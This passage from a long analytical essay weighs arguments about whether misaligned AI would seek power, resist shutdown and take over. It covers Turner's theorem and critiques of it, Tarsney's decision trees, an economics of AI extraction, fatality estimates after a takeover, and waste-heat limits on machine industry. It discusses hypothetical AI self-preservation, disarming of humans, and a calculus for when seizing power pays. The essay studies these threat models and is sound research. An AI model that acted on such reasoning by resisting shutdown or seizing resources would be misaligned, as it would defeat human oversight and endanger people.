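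Proving the conjecture in this model would be hard. John Wentworth, who reviewed Turner's post, pointed out that each state describes the whole world, so the model doesn't divide the world into parts. This makes it difficult to talk about resources or about two agents competing for the same ones. He suggested starting from strategy games, where players build and lose many things but only a few totals, such as gold or timber, matter far into the future. Players with different long-term goals would then compete for the same few totals now. Turner agreed with the criticism. Wentworth's idea is closer to Price's warning than the theorem is, but he offers it only as an intuition in the review.

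The theorem is also about perfect agents, and trained systems are rarely perfect. Turner and Tadepalli therefore extended it in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to *retargetable* decision procedures, which people can redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting. They examined procedures ranging from optimal to random choice and found that many are retargetable. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this result to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power under most reward functions, insofar as they optimise the reward function from their training.

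That condition may well not hold. In May 2023 Turner added a note to his post saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. Developers use rewards to adjust a system's behaviour during training, and the resulting system need not be trying to get rewards.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

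Thorstad calls his first objection *premise shifting*. The theorem concerns agents that avoid being switched off. Avoiding shutdown matters if an agent is already pursuing something disastrous, because people will then want to stop it, but the theorem doesn't show that agents will pursue anything disastrous. An agent that wants to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales also seeks power in this sense, because it wants to be in a good position to do so.

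This objection succeeds completely against anyone who cites the theorem as proof that machines will seize resources. But it doesn't show that the conjecture is false. An agent that resists being switched off would be dangerous even if it started with a modest goal, because people expect to make mistakes with AI and plan to correct them by using the off switch. Of the five premises behind Price's warning, the theorem gives some support to the fifth, that people can't stop the machines, and very little to the third, that the machines' goals call for resources people need.

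Thorstad uses work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow to answer anyone who might fill the gap by arguing that the best way to keep options open is to take everything. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to favor keeping options open, but he argues that disempowering people may close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He adds that a bias towards having options is not a bias towards making those options as secure as possible.

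Gallow's point is stronger for a machine that people can no longer threaten. A machine can destroy humanity or an old forest later but can't bring either back, so sparing them keeps more possibilities open. But people who can still shut a machine down threaten all of its options at once, so it would have a reason to disarm them, though not necessarily to kill them. A machine that already knew it wanted only furniture would also have no use for a living forest, however many possibilities the forest kept open.

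Thorstad's second objection, *threat durability*, is that a danger is much less serious if it has an easy fix. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can explore for ever but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

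The small case shows what has happened. With $k$ outcomes outside and $m$ harmless ones inside, the best outcome lies outside with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

If $k$ is 9, the agent avoids a single off state 90% of the time. If a designer splits that state into 991 kinds of sheep-counting, the figure falls to 0.9%, even though the outside world is the same.

Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem two replies, but neither helps them much. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case people can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a clever agent would see that the sheep are all much alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply, but it means that we can't conclude much from "off" being a single state, because how agents value the states matters, not how many there are.

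Dreamland would fail as a practical safety measure. A machine whose goal is to make furniture has no use for sheep, and it can't make furniture in Dreamland or while switched off. The sensible reason to expect such a machine to avoid being switched off is therefore that it has to make furniture in the real world. That reason depends on knowing roughly what the machine's goal is, and the counting was supposed to work without such knowledge. So the objection seriously weakens the theorem as a forecast, but it does little to weaken Tallinn's simpler argument that a machine can't do its job once it is off.

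Thorstad's third objection is the most important. He calls it the *motivational inertness* of relabelling, meaning that agents act on the values they have, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If someone swapped these numbers, he would rob her. Now suppose he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and a crime has the highest value in 18 of them. The two extra crimes raise the share of relabellings that favour crime from half to three quarters, but they don't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

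He takes the theorem's defenders to mean that an agent with safe values is lucky, because it could easily have ended up with a rearranged version of those values. He replies that he learned his own values, so they aren't a matter of luck in that sense. He adds that even an imperfect machine with imperfect training could learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

Because of this objection, the count can't be read as a probability. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They acknowledge that some relabellings are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner's post offers an analogy. If you had good reason to think that typing random strings would usually make your computer blow up and kill you, you wouldn't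 type your thesis on the grounds that a thesis isn't random. You would type nothing until you understood what causes the explosions.

The comparison is fair as a call for caution, but people could learn a lot about such a computer by carefully testing a few strings. Thorstad's objection is reassuring only to the extent that training reliably produces good values, and he offers little on that point beyond his example of a decent upbringing. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic about training than he is. The theorem can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't model training.

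### What Tarsney's results add

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the critics have missed something true, and in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) he tries to prove a more general result. Instead of a board game with rewards at every step, he uses decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. He calls each set of probabilities over the outcomes a *lottery*, and defines an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

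He then imagines an agent with random values. It maximises its *expected utility*, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An observer who knows nothing else about the agent has no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another, can't rule out any set of values, and assumes only that it isn't indifferent among all the outcomes. Several results support the idea that such an agent seeks power:

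- If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If a position widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.
- If a position does this only after someone relabels the outcomes, the agent is still more likely than not to choose it.

Money, energy and computing power help with almost anything, so they come close to widening the range of lotteries open to an agent in every direction. Tarsney admits that this takes quite a bit of idealization. Survival usually does the same, because an agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, and it could get much the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing.

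Gallow had warned that results like these can be empty. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, then it is useful by definition, and calling it useful tells us nothing. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent may accept some sacrifice or risk to gain power, which isn't empty. But he concedes that almost every real choice involves giving up some possibilities to gain others, so one position will rarely offer everything another does.

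His main limiting result concerns those ordinary choices. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what a random agent will choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence, which are easy to follow with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto a single outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 25%, and each of the rest has a probability of one in twelve. Now take two agents. One is easy to please and values nine outcomes at 1 and the worst at 0. The other is hard to please and values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Their expected utilities are:

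| Agent | Can veto one outcome | Can boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto and the hard-to-please agent prefers the boost. Neither position is simply more powerful, so an observer can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is choosing.

The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney doesn't think anyone will have this much power, but coming close would be nearly as attractive. He therefore expects his results to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of a machine with a good chance of controlling everything than of one with many powerful rivals, for which grabbing power is risky and rules out things like a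 quiet private life.

How tempting the attempt is depends on what the agent would give up. Suppose it values near-absolute power at 1 and failure at 0, and expects a value of $v$ if it carries on peacefully. If its chance of success is $q$, it does better by trying whenever

$$q > v.$$

A machine that expects 0.95 from peaceful cooperation will try to seize resources only if it is more than 95% sure of winning, while one that expects 0.05 will try even with a one-in-ten chance. So to make themselves safer, people can lower the machine's chance of winning, $q$, with better security, or raise the value it expects from cooperation, $v$, by building machines that are satisfied with little, as Shulman proposed.

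This calculation also gives Thorstad a reason not to rob a bank, since he has a salary and a comfortable life to lose and the robbery would bring him nothing close to absolute power. But he would say the odds have nothing to do with his reluctance, and he is surely right. Tarsney allows that a machine might also be averse to power-seeking itself, but points out that an observer who knows nothing about its values has no more reason to expect this aversion than an attraction to power. Developers do know something about their machines, though, and can try to train them to have this aversion.

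Tarsney leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, and who would all give way if one of them asked for something else. In his sense, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. People and an indifferent machine might well want different things from the same land, so the example is little reassurance in Price's case. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real machines will have random values. He thinks they could have values that make them dislike seeking power, or values good enough that any power they gained would be harmless.

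### Minds with many partial values

Most of these arguments treat an agent as maximising a single number. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen denies that intelligence works like this. He traces values back to the need of living things to keep themselves going. An animal that had to eat a poisonous berry to learn that it was poisonous would soon die, but evolution has given animals a sense of taste that makes them spit out bitter food before it can poison them. Heylighen calls such a mechanism a *vicarious selector*, because it rejects harmful actions before natural selection eliminates the animal.

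Animals have many of these selectors, including pain, thirst, fear and curiosity, and people also have beliefs and social norms. Each deals with a different part of the situation, and the later ones tend to respond to things further ahead. For example, pain makes us pull back from a thorn, while imagination lets us avoid the thorn bush altogether. According to Heylighen, the brain never combines the selectors into one score, but handles conflicts between them through something like a discussion.

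He also argues that no machine could work from a complete scoring of its options. Even buying an ordinary product involves many interacting criteria, such as price, safety, beauty and reliability. With 24 criteria and only ten grades for each, there would be $10^{24}$ combinations to rank. He concludes that any realistic utility function is physically impossible to compute, and that instrumental goals therefore cannot converge.

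That conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine could work out that more electricity would help with its task without ranking every possible state of the world. Similarly, a chess program can't examine every possible game, but it beats every human player by using good approximations. People are the clearest counterexample. By Heylighen's own account, they have many partial values and no overall score, yet they have taken most of the gorillas' land.

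He answers that people compete for resources because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, which makes the systems submissive, if anything. An AI system also does nothing to maintain itself. If the electricity failed, it would stop, and the data centre's staff would have to fix the problem.

This is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to have an animal's hunger for land or status. It doesn't answer Omohundro or Tallinn, who describe machines that protect their power supply only because they need it to do a job. A chatbot that answers one question at a time may never need to do this, but a company might tell an AI agent to keep a service running at all hours, which would give the agent a reason to protect its electricity supply. Selecting agents for usefulness may even favor those that are good at getting the resources a task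 needs.

Heylighen thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing. But he also says these learned values lack the persistence and force that values have in living creatures. Human writing also contains plenty of ambition, and if he is right, a model's respect for human life may be as shallow as the ambition it learns.

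Still, a language model more plausibly has many partial values, as he describes, than a single goal such as making paperclips. A model with many values, some of them learned from people, would probably have at least one that counted against turning farmland into factories. Whether it changed what the model did would depend on its strength compared with the others, just as a town's decision to build a road through its woods depends on how much residents value the woods compared with the road.

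## The case that machines would keep the Earth habitable

Some writers accept that machines may come to dominate the planet and pursue their own goals, but still expect the Earth to remain habitable, with temperatures, air, water and land that suit people and ecosystems. Their reasons differ. A machine might need a living planet itself, or gain more by keeping people productive. It might find that leaving the Earth alone meant giving up almost nothing. Or it might care about people very slightly, which could be enough if sparing them meant giving up little.

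### Lovelock's shared need for a cool planet

The scientist James Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicts that electronic beings, which he calls cyborgs, will emerge from today's AI, think 10,000 times faster than people and regard us as we regard plants. He thinks they will still need us, because the Sun is slowly getting hotter and the Earth depends on living things to stay cool. Plants take carbon dioxide out of the air and cool their surroundings directly. An NZ Herald article gives his example of a conifer that stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water.

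Lovelock expects no war between people and machines "because we need each other", as he writes in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract from his book. But he doesn't expect them to be equals. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he thinks cyborgs may exhibit live humans, much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

The argument depends on machines and people needing the same conditions. Euronews (2019) reports Lovelock's view that neither could tolerate temperatures beyond about 50 °C, but that limit doesn't fit either very well. In very humid air, people can't survive for long at even 35 °C, because sweating no longer cools them. Manufacturers rate many industrial chips for surroundings of up to 85 °C, so the planet could become far too hot for people while the chips kept working. It could also become far too cold for people, since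 the same chips work at −40 °C and lose heat more easily in cold surroundings. Machines may well want to keep the Earth from overheating, but they would have no reason to stop cooling it when our crops failed. *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that far more climates suit electronics than suit people.

Lovelock's case is weaker for air and water. Oxygen and moisture corrode electronics. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed data centre filled with dry nitrogen off Orkney, and later reported that its servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. Its engineers suspected that the nitrogen had helped, as had having no people there to bump the equipment. Chip factories need very pure water, but they can purify seawater and reuse it. Rovers have worked for years on Mars, where an unprotected person would die within minutes.

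Lovelock also believed that electronic life couldn't keep the planet cool without plants and other living things, but he suggested that cyborgs might cover large areas of the Earth with mirrors to do some of the cooling. On average, a mirror might reflect about 100 watts per square metre more into space than ordinary ground does. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, so mirrors over roughly 4% of the Earth's surface would offset it. That is a larger area than all the world's cropland, so a machine could keep the Earth at a temperature people like and still leave them with nowhere to grow food.

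In Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, Lovelock acknowledges that the wait until the Sun overheats the Earth would seem an eternity to machines that think so fast, and that they may not worry about it. His argument is more persuasive for early machines, which would depend on ports, power lines and factories that people had built for the present climate. But those machines would have this reason to protect the climate only until they could build their own infrastructure.

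### A ruler that takes only a share

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, thinks a machine's self-interest could protect people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first posted November 2025), he imagines a superintelligence that is indifferent to people and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the machine can buy it or steal it. Thompson asks what the machine would do as people's position gets worse.

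If a government can punish theft, and punishing it costs less than tolerating it, the machine will buy what it wants instead of stealing it. If the machine is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The machine therefore limits how much it takes so that people don't leave.

Now take away the rivals. People have nowhere to go, but if the machine takes everything this year, they will have little reason to mine zinc next year. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its prosperity, because a richer country yields more tax. Let $S$ be what the machine gets by taking everything in the first year, $s$ what it can take in each later year from people who have stopped making much, and $T$ what it gets every year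 from a moderate tax. Thompson assumes that $S$ is larger than $T$ and $T$ is larger than $s$. The machine values zinc next year at a fraction $\delta$ of zinc now. Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

If theft yields 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 10 tonnes every year after that, and the tax yields 40 tonnes every year, the machine will tax as long as it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

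Thompson's last case is a machine that gets only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing only enough zinc for their own use. The machine can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced, so if it is patient enough, it will pay people in advance to produce more. This works only if the machine can't force people to mine. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would give its slaves food, medical care and education whenever doing so raised their output.

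He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is short-sighted. He expects machines to be patient because they have no natural lifespan. That is plausible, but a long life doesn't guarantee patience. Suppose a machine thinks 10,000 times faster than people, as Lovelock assumed, and discounts the future by 1% for each year of its own experience. It would steal, because it would value next year's zinc at about $10^{-44}$ of this year's ($0.99^{10{,}000}$).

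The model also applies to pollution. Thompson says a patient ruler would keep pollution at a sustainable level, because damage to people's resources lowers the output the ruler can tax. Such a ruler would look after farmland and the health of miners, but would have no reason to protect a rainforest that added nothing to tax revenue.

Competition between machines helps people in Thompson's account, but it would do less to keep the Earth habitable. A miner can move away from a greedy ruler but can't escape the atmosphere. Rival machines, like the firms that shared a water supply, would each bear only part of the damage they did. People might therefore keep more of their zinc than they would under a single machine, but have worse air.

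### When people have nothing to sell

In Thompson's main cases, the machine wants something that people make, which protects them. As Bostrom warned, that protection ends once the machine can do better without them. If robots could get more zinc from the same mines than the tax yields, and the machine lost nothing by replacing people, even a very patient machine would replace them.

If replacing people requires a large investment at the start, a more patient machine is more likely to do it. For example, the investment might be equivalent to 500 tonnes of zinc, with robots producing 70 tonnes a year from the second year and the other numbers unchanged. The machine will then replace people if it values next year's zinc at more than about 94% of this year's. A less patient machine would go on taxing them. Thompson's reassuring assumption about patience therefore becomes a reason for alarm once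 machines can do the work better than people.

He expects human work to keep its value because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 1,000 circuit boards or mine 100 kilograms of zinc, while a person can make one board or mine 10 kilograms. For each kilogram of zinc mined, the machine gives up 10 boards, while the person gives up only a tenth of a board. Both gain if the machine buys zinc at one board per kilogram. Thompson similarly expects a superintelligence to leave zinc to people and save its thinking for things like interstellar engineering.

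Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), accepts the principle of comparative advantage but denies that it protects anyone. He argues that the usual calculation assumes both parties survive and keep their property, and doesn't show that trading with people is worth more to the machine than their land is. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that the principle determines who should do which task, but not whether the pay is enough to live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

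The same comparison is unfavorable to people. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. A solar farm on that much land might supply 20 kilowatts on average, around 200 times the 100 watts on which a human body runs. Once land became scarce, a machine would benefit from leaving that cropland to a person only if the person could do more for it with 100 watts than it could do with 20,000. Machines would presumably fill the deserts first, which might give people a long time before machines competed with them for cropland.

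Thompson considers a machine that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal but might still do great damage as a side effect. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, following the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that a polluter and its victims can strike a bargain if the bargain is easy to make and enforce. But people can only bribe a machine with something it wants, and they have nothing to offer if it can already make everything it wants with fewer resources than they can.

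### The price of a little sunlight

Even a machine with no use for people might leave them alone if the Earth was too small to matter. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius $r$ at a distance $d$, so it intercepts a fraction of the Sun's light equal to

$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{r^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5\times10^{-10},$$

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Suppose a machine surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. It could leave a gap for the Earth and hardly notice the loss.

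Yudkowsky replies by comparing the machine to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who had about $170 billion. The same fraction of that is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but whether he does depends on whether he wants to, and his wealth is almost no evidence of that. Similarly, a machine that doesn't care about anything on Earth does slightly better without the gap, so it has no reason to leave one.

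This fully answers the claim that the size of the Solar System is enough to protect us. It also answers the suggestion that a machine might stop at a few solar panels. Even if one did, someone could still build a machine with larger goals. Yudkowsky remarks that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

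Keeping the Earth habitable may require machines to give up more than the sunlight that reaches it. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that a machine could in principle turn mass into computation. If it took the Sun apart, the Earth would get no sunlight. By leaving the Sun whole, a machine confined to the Solar System would give up nearly all the mass it could use. A machine that could reach every star in the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion, would give up at most one star in 100 billion.

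All these figures describe a machine that already works in space on an enormous scale. But its first mines, factories and launch sites would have to be on the Earth. At that stage it would have only the Earth's resources, so sparing them would mean giving up a large share of what it could use. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, adds in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, that a machine can use both the Earth and the Sun, and that living things are worth burning for fuel whenever they yield more energy than it takes to collect them.

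The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to that post, thinks the damage would mostly come from speed. A machine that developed as fast as it could would wreck the climate with its industrial by-products, which he finds more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere. Keeping the Earth liveable would then delay the machine, he guesses by closer to a month than a year, and a month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years.

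But a month could matter a great deal to a machine with rivals. Suppose that two equal machines each double in size every month, and one waits a month to protect the climate. The one that waited will be half the size of the other when they divide up the Solar System, and may get a third of the total instead of half. A lone machine would lose almost nothing from the same delay. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.

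### How little concern might be enough

Christiano estimates that sparing humanity would take between a billionth and a trillionth of a machine's resources. He argues that even a tiny preference for or against our survival would therefore matter more than the resources the machine could gain by killing us. A trillionth of what humanity has is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, including preserving the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects that minds usually acquire their preferences in a messy way, so a machine that had dealt with people and owed its existence to them could easily end up with some slight regard for them. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would let us be confident it wouldn't.

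Still, he thinks a takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people. Besides a war between AIs, he worries that weak AIs might kill people to win control, or that an AI might want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre. In another discussion, *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*, he also mentions AIs that care a bit but fail to coordinate, and AIs that feel something like spite.

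Soares replies that he was writing about machines that don't care about people at all. He thinks that making a machine care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. He accepts that a machine might well care a little about something similar to people, but expects it to replace them with a version it prefers. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might end up changing it to stop animals suffering.

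Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, that a slight concern for people can take many forms and that very few of them lead to a good future. They give three illustrations, which they do not intend as predictions. A machine with a slight wish for free people to get what they want might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Another might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. A third might value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

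The examples show that "caring a little" is too vague to be reassuring, but not that the result would usually be as bad as death. In most of them, the machine ignores the objections of the people it is supposed to be helping. A machine that wanted people to get what they want could ask them, and most people would object to being edited. Evolution gave us some concern for weaker creatures without anybody designing it, which counts against the idea that slight concern is nearly as difficult to produce as perfect goals. Evolution is only one example, though, and our concern has often failed to save those creatures.

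Competition might also eliminate an AI's slight concern for people. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* includes the argument that small amounts of caring are especially likely to disappear if AIs keep building other AIs. An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on people would hardly fall behind its competitors, just as a firm hardly falls behind by spending 1% of its earnings on them. But a month's delay to protect people would set the AI back far more.

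### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt tries to combine these considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, and guesses that, on average, about half of the people then alive would die, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

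Much of the danger comes from industrial growth. Greenblatt gives about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they cared or because another powerful being, such as an alien civilisation, might reward them for it. He gives about a 20% chance that such a motive would fail, perhaps because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough ($0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$). After a few adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth would kill everyone. If it didn't, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, since killing them might make it easier to win or keep power. A very slight concern for people wouldn't prevent that, because risking defeat to spare them would mean giving up much more than a billionth of the AIs' resources.

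Levin thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely because people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody but, when they do kill, often kill everyone on board. He expects a takeover to kill about 89% of people on average. The disagreement is largely about whether a machine could disarm people without killing them. Neither writer has data on that, so the percentages are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

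### Whether saving people would save ecosystems

These estimates count only human deaths, but Price and Tallinn's warning covered the environment too. A machine with a slight concern for people would have a cheaper way to satisfy it than protecting the planet. Greenblatt says that it might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter. He ranks the options by cost:

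| What the machine preserves | Greenblatt's rough cost, as a share of its resources | What happens to ecosystems |
|---|---|---|
| People as digital copies | About a trillionth, possibly less | It can destroy them |
| People in shelters | Between the other two | It can destroy them |
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Probably less than a billionth | They survive |

Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would be enough to run the bodies of eight billion people. The Earth receives about 200,000 times that much from the Sun. Growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it, so the true requirement would be higher, but people in shelters could still live on a very small part of the sunlight that forests and oceans use. A machine that cared about people just enough to provide the shelters would not preserve the forests.

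People have treated other species this way. Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of the Asian steppe, died out in the wild in the 1960s and survived only because zoos had kept some. Conservationists could begin returning it to Mongolia in the 1990s because the steppe was still there, but people in a shelter might have no habitable place to return to.

Ecosystems would be safer if the machine cared about other species for their own sake, although it might then see no need to keep people. They would also be safer if it cared about what people want and not only about their survival. Most people want forests, rivers and open sky, so a machine that respected their wishes would have to preserve much of the living world as well. Greenblatt estimates that this would still take less than a billionth of its resources.

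## How much machine growth the Earth could bear

Christiano and Greenblatt expect much of the damage to the planet to come from rapid industrial growth, before machines move most of their work into space. Whether they are right depends partly on how large machine industry could grow before it harmed living things. Some well-known physics and a few assumptions about growth are enough to estimate that size roughly.

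### The heat budget

Nearly all the energy that machines use turns into *waste heat*. A chip that draws 100 watts warms its surroundings as much as a 100-watt heater does, whatever it computes. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of sunlight. People use about 20 TW of energy in all. Data centres used an average of about 0.055 TW in 2025.

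Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, treat the whole planet as a single surface. If $F$ is the sunlight it absorbs, $Q$ the heat that machines add and $T_0$ the original temperature, the warming $\Delta T$ is given by

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0} = \left(1+\frac{Q}{F}\right)^{1/4} - 1.$$

The power of one quarter appears because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. The Earth averages about 288 kelvin (15 °C), so adding heat equal to 1% of the sunlight it absorbs, or 1,200 TW, would warm it by about 0.7 °C.

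That is probably too low, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The usual best estimate is that the 4 watts per square metre from doubled carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth by about 3 °C. Spread over the Earth's surface, 1,200 TW is about 2.4 watts per square metre, which would cause about 1.8 °C of warming if the Earth responded in the same way. So one to two degrees is a reasonable range.

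To produce that much heat, data centres would have to use about 22,000 times as much power as they did in 2025. That takes between 14 and 15 doublings. At 15% growth a year, it takes

$$\frac{\ln 22{,}000}{\ln 1.15} \approx 72 \text{ years}.$$

This includes only the heat from the data centres. Nuclear power stations turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so if they supplied the power, the total heat would be about three times as large and the Earth would reach the same point about eight years sooner.

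### From a warmer planet to a dead one

Balbi and Lingam studied how long any technological species could keep increasing its energy use on a planet like the Earth. They took three danger points from earlier research. Based on their formula, the table shows how much heat would be needed to reach each point and how long data centres growing at 15% a year would take to produce it.

| Average warming | Possible result | Added heat | Years from 2025 |
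|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Biodiversity collapses | 10,000 TW | 87 |
| 12 °C | Large areas become too hot for people and many other mammals | 21,000 TW | 92 |
| 42 °C | The planet starts losing its water to space | 87,000 TW | 102 |

The oceans would be lost only about 30 years after the first degree or so of warming. Feedbacks would make all these dates earlier. Greater efficiency would delay them, but even a tenfold cut in waste heat would add only about 16 years.

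Waste heat would not stop the machines in time to save people. Warming of 42 °C would raise the average surface temperature to 57 °C, which many industrial chips can withstand. Machines could also cool the planet with Lovelock's mirrors if they had a reason to.

Balbi and Lingam estimate that a planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years at a growth rate of around 1% a year. In their view, a growing species could die out, stop growing, or move its industry into space.

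### Why the growth may not continue

The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), does a similar calculation for all human energy use, which has grown by roughly 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century. If that continued, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. In 1,300 years people would need the Sun's entire output, and 1,100 years later they would need that of every star in the Milky Way, although light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

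Murphy extends past growth rates far into the future to show that doing so is absurd, not to predict what will happen. Growth so far has relied on a rising population and a single store of fossil fuels, and it has already slowed. He expects energy use to peak, possibly within decades, long before waste heat becomes a serious problem.

Growth of 15% a year is even harder to sustain. After about 42 years, data centres would use as much energy as all of humanity does now. Reaching 1,200 TW would take about another 30 years and require building the equivalent of 59 more of today's energy systems. Customers would have to want all that computing, and suppliers would need enough copper, chips and power lines. The IEA's projections for 2035 imply average growth of about 4% to 13% a year. At 4%, reaching 1,200 TW would take about 250 years.

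These are good reasons to doubt that data centres run by people for paying customers will overheat the planet. They are weaker for the machines in Price's warning, which might build their own mines, power stations and robots without waiting for customers. If such an industry started at the size of today's data centres and doubled every year, it would reach 1,200 TW in under 15 years. The heat budget limits how many doublings the Earth can bear, but nobody knows how long each would take or whether one a year is possible.

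Murphy doubts that any economy could keep growing indefinitely without using more energy. Suppose half of all spending is on physical goods, their supply stops growing, and the rest of the economy keeps expanding tenfold each century. After 200 years, physical goods would make up only about 0.5% of spending. Food and energy would be almost free, and one person could buy them all and then raise the price. Murphy takes this as a sign that the growth would have to stop. In an economy where machines hold most of the wealth, this scenario would also resemble Pueyo's fear that people will be unable to afford food while everything else booms.

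Economists have begun to include waste heat in their models. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* presents a model in which growth can continue in the long run only if people do something about the heat.

### The land budget

Solar power eases the heat limit because most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the ground anyway. A solar farm adds heat only because its dark panels absorb some light that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add at most about 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they supplied, because the Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight.

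Real panels do worse, since they turn only part of the sunlight they absorb into electricity. Suppose a panel converts 20% of the sunlight that hits it and reflects 10%. For each watt of electricity, it adds half a watt of heat on grassland that reflects 20% of sunlight, and a full watt on pale sand that reflects 30%. Both are less than the heat from a nuclear power station, which releases three watts for each watt it supplies.

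But sunlight is spread thinly, so solar power needs a lot of land. If solar farms averaged 40 watts per square metre over day and night, 1,000 TW would need

$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{W}}{40\ \text{W/m}^2} = 2.5\times10^{13}\ \text{m}^2,$$

or 25 million square kilometres. That is about a sixth of all land and roughly one and a half times the area of the world's cropland.

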